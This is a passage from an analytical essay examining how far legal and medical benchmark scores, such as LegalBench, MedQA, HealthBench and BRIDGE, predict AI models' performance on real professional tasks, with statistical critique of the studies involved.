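This strong correlation suggests that LegalBench scores still give some indication of which models do better at longer legal work. But the margin of error is wide, from about 0.4 to 0.95 by a common approximation. Some of the eleven models are also closely related, such as Inkling and Inkling Small, so the group provides less evidence than eleven unrelated models would.

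The result depends heavily on which models are in both rankings. Two more models, Qwen 3.8 Max and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, appear in both under names that differ only by a date code, so they may not be the same versions. Including them lowers ρ to 0.66.

None of the eleven models comes from OpenAI or Anthropic, which may matter even more. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ranked second on LegalBench, but it is not among the 44 models that Vals AI lists for Harvey's tasks. Its successor, Fable 5.2, is listed, and it ranked 37th after passing only 5% of the tasks. If Fable 5.1 had also passed 5%, adding it to the original eleven would lower ρ to 0.52.

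The ranking on Harvey's tasks is uncertain as well. Kimi K3 finished ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash by the equivalent of one task out of 120. Artificial Analysis, another company that tests models, runs its own version of the benchmark and ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, while Vals AI ranks it twelfth. The two companies use different scoring rules and do not test all the same models, but if rankings from two versions of the same legal tasks differ this much, no exam's ranking could closely match both.

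Even if ρ were 0.81, one could infer little about the quality of a model's work from its LegalBench score. Wonder Full and Gemini 3.8 Flash are less than half a point apart on LegalBench, yet Wonder Full passed almost twice as many of Harvey's tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro has the lowest LegalBench score of the eleven models but passed nearly three times as many tasks as Inkling, which ranks just above it. The best of these models failed nearly three quarters of the tasks, which could not have been predicted from the LegalBench scores alone.

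### Restriction of range

Correlations also depend on how widely the models differ in ability. Almost any sensible test will put a mix of very weak and very strong models in roughly the right order. When researchers compare only the best few, the scores differ little, and other influences, including luck, mostly determine which models do better work. The correlation then falls, even though ability affects the work as much as before. Statisticians call this restriction of range. It also affects the studies of licensed doctors and lawyers in the previous section, which include nobody who failed to qualify.

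A standard formula gives the size of the effect for Pearson's *r*, provided that the link is a straight line with the same amount of scatter at every score. If *r* is the correlation across all models, and *u* is the spread of benchmark scores in the narrower group divided by the spread across all models, the correlation in the narrower group is

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²).

Suppose benchmark scores correlate with practical performance at 0.8 across all models. Among leading models with half the spread of scores found across all models, the correlation would be about 0.55. With a quarter of the spread, it would be about 0.32.

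The legal figures show the same pattern. Across all eleven models ρ is 0.81, but it is 0.43 among the six with the highest LegalBench scores and −0.10 among the other five. These groups are too small for the exact values to mean much. Still, LegalBench scores predict quite well which group performs better in practice, but are much less useful for ranking models within each group.

Saturation is an extreme case. Nine models nearly tied on Vals AI's last MedQA ranking. If researchers compared those models on hospital work and found no correlation with their MedQA scores, they would learn almost nothing about whether MedQA tests something useful to doctors, because scores that differ almost entirely by chance cannot predict which models will perform better.

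The opposite mistake is to take a correlation from a wide range of models and apply it to a choice between the best ones. The models in the medical study range from early versions of Meta's Llama, small enough to run on a single computer, to GPT-4o. The study's ρ of 0.59 is reasonable evidence that a hospital should prefer a model that scores 85% on MedQA to one that scores 50%. But a hospital buying a model in 2026 is more likely to be choosing between several that score about 96%. The top ten models on LegalBench are within 1.6 points of one another, and a law firm choosing between them would need to know how well LegalBench predicts legal work among those ten. Only three of them are among the eleven models above.

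## Experiments that alter exam questions

A correlation between exam scores and clinical results doesn't show why a model chooses the right option. The choice may come from medical knowledge, memorized questions, or cues in how the options are written. To find out, researchers alter the questions in ways that should make little difference to a person who knows the answer, and measure how far the model's score falls.

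### Removing the correct option

The correct answer to the invented chest-pain question in the first section was aortic dissection. If the options were instead heart attack, pericarditis, lung clot and "none of the other answers", a doctor who recognised a dissection would choose the last one, but a model that picks whichever diagnosis usually appears near the words "chest pain" would probably choose one of the other three.

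*Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) made this change to 100 MedQA questions. A clinician checked the altered questions and kept the 68 for which "none" was the right answer. Six models, instructed to reason step by step, then answered both versions of those questions.

| Model | Original questions | Correct option removed | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
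| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 9 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o | 85–93% | 49–62% | 26–37 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 43% | 38 |

A lower score on the altered questions is slightly weaker evidence of pattern matching than Bedi and colleagues suggest. They argue that both versions require the same clinical reasoning, but MedQA questions often ask for the most likely diagnosis or the best treatment, and it is easier to pick the best of four options than to establish that three are all wrong. When the best treatment is removed, the second best may still be defensible, which is presumably why about a third of the questions were excluded. Nobody tested doctors on the altered questions, and their scores might have fallen too.

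The change resembles one situation in medical practice, in which a doctor asks a model whether a rash is eczema or psoriasis and needs to be told that it is ringworm.

Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, made the same substitution on a much larger scale. They altered 26,077 questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory staff, using this and three other changes, and tested 21 models that anyone can download. On the English version of the final exam for medical graduates, removing the correct option lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score from 83% to 14%. The same model had scored 43% on the altered MedQA questions. The exams differ, but a likely reason for the gap is that Lasik and colleagues allowed models to answer only with an option letter, so the models could not work through the alternatives first.

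One small medical model, MediPhi, improved from 33% to 61% on the Polish version of the exam when the questions were altered, because it tended to choose "none of the answers is correct". On the English version, its score fell from 63% to 20%. A model can therefore do well on altered questions for reasons unrelated to medical knowledge, just as it can on the originals.

### Other changes to options and instructions

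Many Polish exam questions list numbered statements and offer options such as "1, 3 and 4". Others include an option such as "C and D are both correct". Lasik and colleagues removed these combined options and required models to list the correct statements or answers. The table gives the results for the strongest model they tested, Qwen3.5-122B, on the English exam for medical graduates. Each row covers a different group of questions.

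| Change | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| "None of the answers is correct" replaces the correct option | 89% | 57% |
| The model lists the correct statements itself | 84% | 63% |
| The model lists every correct answer itself | 82% | 51% |

Part of the drop comes from lower odds of guessing correctly and the lack of partial credit. A random guess among five options is right 20% of the time, but five statements can form 31 different lists, so a random list is right about 3% of the time. A model that finds only three of four correct statements scores zero.

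Across all the exams, these changes cut Qwen's average from 77% to 47%. A fourth change removed the options, and another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, judged the written answers. Qwen scored 63% on these open questions, and nearly every other model also did better on them than on the altered questions that still had options. If Qwen had depended mainly on hints in the options, the open questions should have been its worst result. The comparison is rough because the open questions were different ones and the judge was somewhat lenient. In a check of 743 answers, it accepted 270, while medical experts accepted 220. Even so, much of the fall to 47% was probably due to unfamiliar and demanding answer formats, and less of it to a lack of medical knowledge.

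Instructions alone can change a model's score. An earlier version of the Polish benchmark included a sample answer, which some models tended to repeat. When Lasik and colleagues removed the sample and restricted the output to valid options, the average score of the medical model Meditron3-70B rose from 17% to 56%. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2026) told 16 models that more than one MedQA option might be correct, and the median score fell from 86% to 80%. Four reasoning models stayed above 90%, while the scores of three other models fell by more than 35%.

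### Questions without their images

Some medical benchmarks pair a short description of a patient with a scan or photograph. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from two sets of journal questions. GPT-5's score fell only from 87% to 83% on the JAMA questions and from 81% to 68% on the New England Journal of Medicine questions. Its scores without images may be legitimate, because the text often describes enough of the case to settle the answer.

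The Microsoft researchers therefore picked 175 New England Journal questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Many consisted of little more than "What is the diagnosis?" The researchers then also altered the answer options. Random guessing would score 20%.

| Change to the options | GPT-5 with the image | GPT-5 without the image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 38% |
| New order | 71% | 32% |
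| "Unknown" replaces one wrong option | 72% | 43% |
| Irrelevant options replace all four wrong ones | 91% | 20% |

The right-hand column shows that GPT-5 was getting information from the options. Exam writers choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, so the options together hint at what the image shows. With four irrelevant options, the hint disappeared and GPT-5 did no better than chance. It also kept naming diagnoses when "Unknown" was available and was the only sensible choice. GPT-4o behaved more appropriately than any other model in the test, usually declining to answer without the image, but under the scoring rule it got only 3%. However, every prompt told the models to reply only with an option, and a student given that instruction in an exam would guess too.

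Gu and colleagues cite the effect of reordering answer options as evidence that models are brittle, but their results support this only when the image is missing. When the image was included, three of the five models scored two to five points higher after reordering, one barely changed and one scored three points lower. Differences of that size on 175 questions could easily be due to chance.

The researchers' most worrying result comes from 40 questions in which they replaced the image with one that matched a previously wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 81% to 48%. A doctor has to go by the patient's scan, even when it doesn't support the usual answer. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read.

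A manual review of the models' explanations also found correct answers supported by features that were not in the image. Scoring only the chosen option misses these errors, which could mislead a doctor who relied on the explanation.

### Cases that unfold in stages

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) moved further from the exam format. It tested 21 models on 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models worked through each case in stages, answering questions about which conditions might explain the symptoms (the differential diagnosis), which tests to order, what the final diagnosis was and how to treat it. Medical students checked the written answers against a key in which several options could be correct.

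In the study, models often failed more than 80% of the differential diagnosis questions, yet their overall scores on a new measure, PrIME-LLM, ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4.

PrIME-LLM plots a model's accuracy on five types of question along the five arms of a radar chart, joins the points and divides the area inside by the area for a perfect model. If the accuracies in order round the chart are *a*₁ to *a*₅, the score is

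(*a*₁*a*₂ + *a*₂*a*₃ + *a*₃*a*₄ + *a*₄*a*₅ + *a*₅*a*₁) / 5.

A model with the same accuracy *a* on every type gets a PrIME-LLM score of *a*², so 80% accuracy becomes 0.64. The models' ordinary accuracy was between 81% and 90%, and their PrIME-LLM scores look lower mostly because of this squaring. The two measures also rank the models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

The failure rate counts an answer as a failure unless it includes every correct option and no wrong one, whereas the accuracies behind PrIME-LLM must give partial credit. Otherwise, a model that failed 80% of differential diagnosis questions could score at most 0.68, even if it were perfect at everything else. If each question lists ten conditions and a model judges each correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all ten right in only 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%, of questions, so its accuracy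 is 85% but its failure rate is 80%.

Differential diagnosis was the weakest stage under either scoring rule. With partial credit, accuracy was about 21 points lower than for the final diagnosis. Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on a single answer too early, but the failure rate can't show this, because answers that list too many conditions also count as failures. They didn't test doctors on the same cases, so there is no human figure to compare with the 80%.

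*Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* compared AI models with doctors on an exam in prenatal diagnosis. ChatGPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every matching question correctly, but on questions built around a patient's case, even the best model scored up to 25 points below the hospital's chief physician. Overall, the models matched or beat a mid-career doctor.

### Memorised questions

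MedQA has been public since 2020, and the journal questions and MSD Manual cases are public too, so any model may have seen them in training. A lower score on altered questions is only weak evidence that it did, because a model that remembered the text of the correct answer could notice that it was missing and choose "none". Remembering individual answers also doesn't explain why GPT-5's score fell to chance when the correct answer was the only original option left, though remembering whole lists of options might.

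Lasik and colleagues tested for memorisation more directly, using a quiz that checks whether a model can tell a question's original wording from reworded copies. They gave it to six models, with 200 questions from each of three years. Models that had memorised the exams should have recognised far more questions from 2015 than from 2026, but these models did not. The estimated share of questions that Qwen3.5-35B recognised was about 9% for 2015 and 10% for 2026. Memorisation therefore probably did little to raise these models' scores on the Polish exams. It could still have raised scores on MedQA, which is in English and far better known.

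### Newer models

Developers can fairly object that many of these models are old. Bedi and colleagues ran their tests in spring 2025, and the scores of their two reasoning models fell far less than those of the other four. Reasoning models also did best with the changed instruction from Pan and colleagues. The leading models of late 2026 are all reasoning models, so their scores may fall less than those of GPT-4o or Llama did.

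The 2026 studies include newer models but don't settle the matter. Rao and colleagues tested Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro but left optional reasoning settings off. Lasik and colleagues tested no leading commercial model, and they restricted output so much that Qwen had little chance to reason. Leaving reasoning off and restricting output make comparisons between models fairer, but a hospital would have no reason to use a model with those limits.

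A newer model can also lose more points than an older one and still be more accurate. When Gu and colleagues swapped the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell 32 points to 52%, while GPT-4o's rose five points to 42%.

### Effects on ranking and level

Altering the questions changes the models' scores much more than their ranking. For the six models in the MedQA experiment, the rank correlation between original and altered scores is 0.81. For the 21 models in the Polish study, it is 0.79, or 0.87 without MediPhi. Both groups include weak and strong models, so the ranking of the best few may be less stable.

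These results therefore cast more doubt on exam scores as a measure of a model's accuracy than as a way of ranking models. A score of 93% on MedQA doesn't mean that a model will be right about 93% of patients, because much of that score depends on having the right answer among the options. A score of 49% on the altered version doesn't imply 49% accuracy at work either, since patients don't arrive with a list of options. None of these experiments compared a model's drop in score with the quality of its clinical work, so they can't show whether models that lose fewer points are better at the job. Tests on real patient records provide more direct evidence of how well models do clinical work.

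### Altering legal questions

All the experiments above are medical. Removing the correct option would not work for most LegalBench tasks, which have only two possible answers. Changing one fact at a time works better for such questions. In the invented question about federal courts in the first section, Ana of Ohio sues Ben of Ohio for $90,000, and the court cannot hear the case because both live in the same state. If Ben moves to Michigan, the answer becomes yes. If the claim rises to $95,000 instead, the answer is still no. A model that answers "no" to all three versions gets two right without applying the rule.

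Checking the explanation can also expose a lucky answer, and LegalBench's rule-application tasks already include this check. A model that said the court cannot hear Ana's original case because $90,000 is too little would have the right conclusion but fail on the reasoning.

GPT-4 ranked lower on the bar exam's essays than on its multiple-choice part. This is weaker evidence because the two parts contain different questions, so the gap cannot show how much the answer options helped.

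## Clinical tasks drawn from real records and rated by clinicians

Hospital notes are full of abbreviations and shorthand that exam questions lack. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) turned text of this kind into 87 tasks in nine languages. Most of the tasks use health records or case reports, and the rest use online consultations between patients and doctors. The tasks include finding symptoms in a note, choosing a diagnosis, assigning billing codes and writing summaries.

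Wu and colleagues tested 95 models. When given only instructions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average score, 44.8 out of 100, and DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.2. DeepSeek-R1 had scored 92 on US medical licensing questions in another study, a contrast Wu and colleagues call "sobering".

Later accounts of the contrast were less accurate. *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care*, a press release from Mass General Brigham, the hospital system that led the work, attributes both the 92 and the 44.8 to one model, but the scores came from two different models. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) added that the best model handled fewer than half of the clinical tasks. But 44.8 is an average score, which a model could get without failing any task outright.

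### Why "92 against 45" does not measure a loss of ability

An exam score is the percentage of questions answered correctly, while the BRIDGE average combines several scoring rules. The best scores also vary greatly by task type.

| Type of task | Scoring rule | Best score in BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one statement follows from another | Accuracy | 87.6 |
| Sorting texts into categories, such as diagnoses | Accuracy | 70.9 |
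| Finding medical terms in a note | F1 | 49.4 |
| Judging how similar two texts are | Accuracy | 48.5 |
| Summarising | ROUGE | 34.7 |
| Finding events and their details | F1 | 31.8 |
| Answering questions in free text | ROUGE | 18.4 |
| Assigning standard medical codes | Accuracy or F1 | 9.9 |

F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of a model's items that are in the answer key, with recall (*R*), the share of the key's items that the model found:

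F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

ROUGE measures how much wording a text shares with a reference text. BRIDGE averages three versions of ROUGE, which compare single words, pairs of neighbouring words, and the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with gaps between the words.

Suppose a doctor makes no clinical mistakes on a miniature version of BRIDGE about one invented patient, a woman with diabetes who came to hospital with a clot in her lung.

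| Task | Answer key | Doctor's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the scan show a clot? | Yes | Yes | 100 |
| List the symptoms | "severe chest pain", "SOB" (shortness of breath) | "chest pain", "SOB" | 50 |
| Give the code for her diabetes | E11.9 (no complications) | E11.65 (with high blood sugar, which her tests show) | 0 |
| Summarise the outcome | "Patient discharged home on apixaban" | "She went home taking apixaban" | 27 |
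| *Average* | | | 44 |

The second answer scores 50 because only one of its two items matches the key's exact wording, so precision and recall are both one half. In the last row, the two sentences share two words out of five, in the same order, but no pair of adjacent words. The three ROUGE scores are therefore 40, 40 and 0, which average 27. If the doctor had written "Patient discharged home on warfarin", which names the wrong drug, the score would have been 78.

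This doctor would get full marks on an exam question about the same patient but 44 here, despite being equally able in both cases. The example deliberately uses harsh cases, and it doesn't show that models read records as well as doctors do. How doctors would score on BRIDGE is unknown because Wu and colleagues didn't test any. They say future evaluations should include a human baseline, and they acknowledge that averaging different measures may introduce inconsistencies.

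Chance levels also differ, from almost nothing on coding or summaries to about 25% on a four-option exam and perhaps 50% on a yes-or-no task. If 0 stood for guessing and 100 for a perfect score, a 92 on a four-option exam would become 100 × (92 − 25) / 75, or about 89. That's a small change for a strong model, but correcting the BRIDGE average in a similar way would require knowing the chance level of every task in it.

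Another result suggests that unfamiliar conventions account for part of the low scores. When Wu and colleagues added five worked examples to each prompt, 91 of the 95 models improved. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 44.2 to 51.4, and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 43.8 to 55.5, the highest score in the study. A model can learn from five randomly chosen examples how long an answer should be and whether to write "severe chest pain" or "chest pain", but it can't learn much medicine from them.

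BRIDGE is still evidence of real weaknesses in the models. Scores on medical coding stayed at around 15% even with examples, and a hospital can't bill with a nearly correct code. Models also had difficulty finding terms and events in notes, the kind of work for which Kim and Yoon found MedQA least informative.

### The same problem in a review of 39 benchmarks

Gong, Bang and colleagues conclude in *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* that exam scores are "insufficient and misleading proxies for clinical readiness". They reviewed benchmarks published up to August 2025 and classed 21 as tests of knowledge, 15 as tests of practice and three as a mixture. Leading models scored 84% to 90% on the knowledge tests and 45% to 69% on the practice tests.

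Those ranges come from published scores, which Gong and colleagues compared side by side without pooling because the benchmarks' measures differed too much for a meta-analysis. Their examples for practice are 46% on DiagnosisArena, 60% on HealthBench and 70% on MedAgentBench, which all test different tasks. Exam scores may well be poor proxies for practice, but unrelated factors could also make the gap between the two ranges larger or smaller.

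HealthBench shows how far a percentage can move even within one benchmark. OpenAI built it from 5,000 conversations about health, for which 262 doctors wrote 48,562 scoring criteria. A model writes the next reply, and a model judge checks it against the criteria for that conversation. In 2026 the following figures were all in circulation:

- Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning*, give 32% as the top score on its "Hard" subset.
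- Gong and colleagues give 60% for the whole benchmark.
- A comparison in *Nature Medicine*, discussed below, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 88%.
- An earlier version of that comparison, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, gave the older GPT-5 97%. It used a rubric based on doctors' consensus and only prompts that needed a single reply.

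GPT-5 didn't get worse at medicine when OpenAI turned it into GPT-5.2. The scoring changed.

A rubric score can also hide which criteria a model misses. Ismail and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on five difficult cases with 184 criteria, each weighted by importance. The models met 80% to 90% of the least important criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. An unweighted count of criteria met would have made these answers look better than they were. However, five cases is a very small sample, and critical criteria may be harder to meet.

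### Tests with one scale

A drop in performance is easier to interpret when only one thing changes. *We Need More Realistic Benchmarks for AI Models in Medicine* describes an early test of this kind, which used hospital records of patients with one of four abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis. Doctors diagnosed 89% of cases correctly on average. The best model, from the generation of Meta's Llama 2, got 73% right when it was given all the relevant information at once. When models had to request examinations, blood tests and scans themselves, the best result fell to 54.9%.

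The 18-point fall reflects a loss in performance, since the diagnoses and the scoring stayed the same. Gong and colleagues cite a similar drop in diagnostic accuracy, from 82% on written case descriptions to 62.7% when the model had to converse with the patient. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) attributes such gaps to benchmarks' unstated assumptions, such as that users write one clear message. Llama 2 is long obsolete, so the 54.9% figure doesn't indicate how models of late 2026 perform.

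More recent benchmarks also include doctors' work. *MedRealMM* (2026) uses Chinese online consultations in which patients uploaded medical images, and scores each doctor's original reply on the same scale as the models' replies. The best of 19 models scored around 50, and the doctors scored higher, even though the service expects them to answer within about 20 seconds. The gap between the models and the doctors came more from unsafe advice than from missing content. Readers can judge a score of 50 only because the doctors' results show that better answers were possible under the same rules.

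*OpenTumorBoard* (2026), whose research team includes people at Microsoft, compares models with tumour boards, the meetings at which surgeons, oncologists and other specialists agree how to treat a patient with cancer. The researchers transcribed YouTube recordings covering 611 cases, then asked 14 models either to answer one specialist's question or to simulate a whole meeting. The best models scored 3.43 out of 5 for agreement with the specialist's answer, but 2.78 for agreement with the board's conclusions.

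Agreement with a board is an imperfect measure of quality, because a second board might have recommended something else for the same patient. A model's score of 2.78 out of 5 would be close to the best anyone could expect if two boards typically agreed at 3, but poor if they typically agreed at 4.5.

### Strong and weak categories in MedHELM

The first section introduced the 121 tasks listed in *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*. To cover them, the researchers assembled 37 benchmarks, 12 of them newly built from health records, and ran nine models on all 37. Each category is scored from 0 to 1.

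| Category | Range across nine models |
|---|---|
| Patient communication and education | 0.76–0.89 |
| Writing clinical notes | 0.74–0.85 |
| Medical research assistance | 0.65–0.75 |
| Clinical decision support | 0.63–0.77 |
| Administration and workflow | 0.53–0.63 |

The MedHELM researchers suggest that models are good at free text and weaker at structured reasoning, and that administrative work may rely on data that developers did not have for training. The scoring rules are another possible explanation. In most of the communication and note-writing benchmarks, three model judges rated quality, and judges seldom give a readable answer a very low mark. All five administration benchmarks compare the output with a fixed key. A note with one wrong detail may score 0.8, whereas a referral decision that doesn't match the key scores zero.

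All nine models struggled to calculate medical values from patients' notes, write database queries and assign billing codes, and these weaknesses are easier to accept as real. Models in BRIDGE also had trouble with codes. But the nine models did best at extracting specific information from notes, which was hard for the models in BRIDGE. "Information extraction" evidently covers tasks of very different difficulty, so a hospital would have to test the one it needs.

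The newest results point to a different order of strengths. *InclusionMed* (2026) reports scores on HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of clinicians' chats with models, for systems released in the second half of 2026:

| Type of work | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and carrying out treatment | 53.8 | 58.4 | 55.5 |
| Research and teaching | 55.4 | 60.0 | 57.4 |
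| Assessment and diagnosis | 59.4 | 62.9 | 60.8 |
| Follow-up and monitoring | 61.8 | 85.2 | 70.1 |
| Healthcare services and management | 74.6 | 84.5 | 78.0 |

Management tasks had the highest or nearly the highest scores here, while administration tasks had the lowest in MedHELM. Both results can be right because the two labels cover different tasks. All three models scored lower on treatment than on diagnosis, as did eight of the ten leading models on another benchmark, PhysicianBench. Alaa and colleagues found that MedQA emphasises diagnosis over treatment, so it tests these models more on what they do better.

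The MedHELM researchers say that general benchmarks cannot reliably predict a model's place in MedHELM. They point out that GPT-4o fell from the 80th percentile on general rankings to the 56th on MedHELM, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from the 86th to the 44th. But MedHELM compared nine leading models, and the 44th percentile means sixth place among them. If the general rankings also included weaker models, both models would have dropped even if their relative ability had not changed.

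### Summaries of clinical text

Two doctors can summarise the same visit well in different words, so a summary has no single correct answer. But it can still go wrong by omitting the patient's allergy, inventing an examination, or changing a dose. Gong and colleagues cite a large evaluation of notes written by models, in which a significant share of the invented statements could have affected the patient's treatment.

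For MedHELM, 20 clinicians rated 31 notes that models had written from conversations between doctors and patients, together with 25 answers to patients' questions. They gave separate marks for accuracy, completeness and clarity. An invented fact lowers the first mark and an omission the second. Model judges used the same criteria on a wider set of outputs and gave average marks out of 5 of:

- 4.7 to 5.0 for clarity
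- 3.9 to 4.4 for accuracy
- 3.4 to 3.8 for completeness

The judges therefore complained most often about omissions. These are hard for a busy doctor to notice, because a clear, fluent note gives no sign that something is missing.

The MedHELM researchers then checked how well automatic scores matched the clinicians' ratings. They used the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

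| Automatic score | Agreement with clinicians |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence of words) | 0.36 |
| BERTScore (similarity of meaning, estimated by a language model) | 0.44 |
| Three model judges | 0.47 |

Word overlap did worst, as the warfarin example would suggest, but the differences are small for a sample of 56 texts. Agreement among the clinicians themselves was only 0.43 (discussed in a later section). Overlap scores still had some value. The judges came substantially closer to the clinicians in about a third of individual cases, and the automatic measures did in slightly more than a quarter.

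This affects how to read the summarisation results in BRIDGE, which rely on ROUGE. Gemma 2 27B, a fairly small Google model, scored highest, above both GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. Its summaries may be better, or their wording may just be closer to that of the reference texts. A clinician could tell which by reading the summaries, but ROUGE measures only overlap in wording.

One alternative is to show doctors two outputs without naming the models and ask which they prefer. CLEVER, a method proposed by Kocaman and others, does this for summaries, information extraction and questions about research. This avoids the need for a reference text, but it only ranks the outputs, so a doctor may prefer one of two summaries even though both omit a patient's allergy.

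### Cases chosen because they are hard

*ClinEdge* (Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan, 2026) tested seven systems on 32 real patient cases, nearly all with an X-ray or other image and most from orthopaedics. An orthopaedic surgeon judged whether each answer would be acceptable care if someone acted on it, and a panel of 19 doctors reviewed every verdict. Only 47 of the 224 answers (21%) passed. Microsoft's Copilot and the open-weight model Sarvam 105B passed eight cases each, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash passed seven each, and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol passed five.

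The mistakes are more informative than the pass rate. Systems often found one fracture and stopped looking for a second. In one case, a 73-year-old woman had knee pain after a fall, three years after a knee replacement. All seven systems failed this case. Most wrongly reported a fracture near the implant, and two recommended a new knee replacement, which the graders considered entirely unnecessary. In another case, all seven chose the correct option, but three had misread the image.

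The 21% figure would be very misleading as a measure of everyday performance, and Sharma and colleagues warn against using it that way. They included only cases with a feature they expected to make a model fail. Some wrong options in the multiple-choice cases were mistakes the systems had made when answering freely. No doctors took the test, so no data support the claim that a surgical trainee should be able to handle such material. The researchers also disclose that they may sell graded evaluations on the unpublished cases.

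Six of the cases appear in both multiple-choice and free-response formats. In 16 of 42 comparisons, a system passed one format and failed the other. Sharma and colleagues conclude that the format has a real effect because the margin of error excludes zero. That doesn't follow, since each system answered each version only once and, as they report elsewhere, a system could give different answers to the same question on different days. Some of the 16 reversals would probably have occurred even if the format had stayed the same. The test would need repeated answers in both formats to separate the effect of format from this variation.

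ClinEdge also can't rank the systems. The gap between eight passes and five could easily be due to chance, so it provides no evidence for or against using exam scores to choose between them. ClinEdge does show that systems from leading developers make confident, serious errors on some real cases.

### General models against specialist clinical tools

The studies so far mostly concern how well models perform, but a dispute in 2026 was about how they rank. In *Nature Medicine*, Vishwanath and colleagues compared three general models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two products for clinicians that base their answers on medical literature.

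EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* summarises a comparison of these three general models with two medical tools. Gemini led on MedQA with 97.4%, and all three general models beat OpenEvidence (89.6%) and UpToDate (88.4%). The general models also led on HealthBench and on 100 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Twelve clinicians rated the answers to those 100 questions without knowing which system had produced them. MedQA scores therefore predicted which group would do better on real questions.

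The 2025 version of the study gives enough figures to check the ranking of all five systems. The last column comes from the 2026 version, which used newer general models.

| System | MedQA, 2025 | HealthBench, 2025 | HealthBench, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 96.2% | 97.0% | 88.0% |
| Gemini | 94.6% | 90.5% | 79.3% |
| Claude | 91.4% | 87.7% | 77.0% |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 74.3% | 62.6% |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 75.2% | 61.3% |

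The five systems ranked in almost the same order on MedQA and HealthBench in 2025, with a rank correlation of 0.9. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation that high would occur only about one time in 24. MedQA scores were a less reliable guide to HealthBench scores among the general models. In the 2026 version, Gemini had the best MedQA score but scored almost nine points below GPT on HealthBench.

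OpenEvidence rejected the study. AusDoc's *‘Irredeemable flaws’* reports that the company accused the researchers of bias and flawed methods. Kucharski, in *Benchmark bickering*, quotes the company's first objection, that the general models may have seen the benchmark questions in training (contamination). This objection is fair for the MedQA results and perhaps for HealthBench, which OpenAI created, but much weaker for the 100 questions from doctors. According to EMARKETER, OpenEvidence complained that the researchers had not released those questions, but that makes them unlikely to be in a model's training data. It also prevents outsiders from checking whether they were a fair sample.

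There are other reasons for caution. In the journal's *Peer Review File*, one reviewer found "fundamental flaws" in the first version's design and conclusions, though the same reviewer thought the basic observation might be right. In the 2025 version, one of the researchers disclosed consulting work for Google. Each of the two clinical tools has the same MedQA score in both versions, which suggests that the researchers reused answers collected in autumn 2025 and compared them with answers from newer general models.

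Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*. They used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence. 149 doctors compared pairs of answers in their own specialty without knowing which system wrote each one. The main measure was the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost.

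| System | Accuracy | Usefulness in practice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +29.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −13.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | +3.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −19.4 |

Doctors judged OpenEvidence more accurate than GPT-5.5 in 45% of comparisons and less accurate in 15%, and saw no difference in the rest. The brevity of GPT-5.5's answers may have lowered its ratings. Its answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and every system tended to be rated more accurate when its answer was longer. Length can't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long as its own.

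OpenEvidence's involvement is a more serious concern. The questions came from its own users, who presumably ask it the kinds of question it answers well. The company also sent out the surveys and, according to a news article in the medical journal JMIR, paid the doctors who completed them, although none of the researchers work for it. About half of the doctors had OpenEvidence accounts, and its lead was smaller among those who did not.

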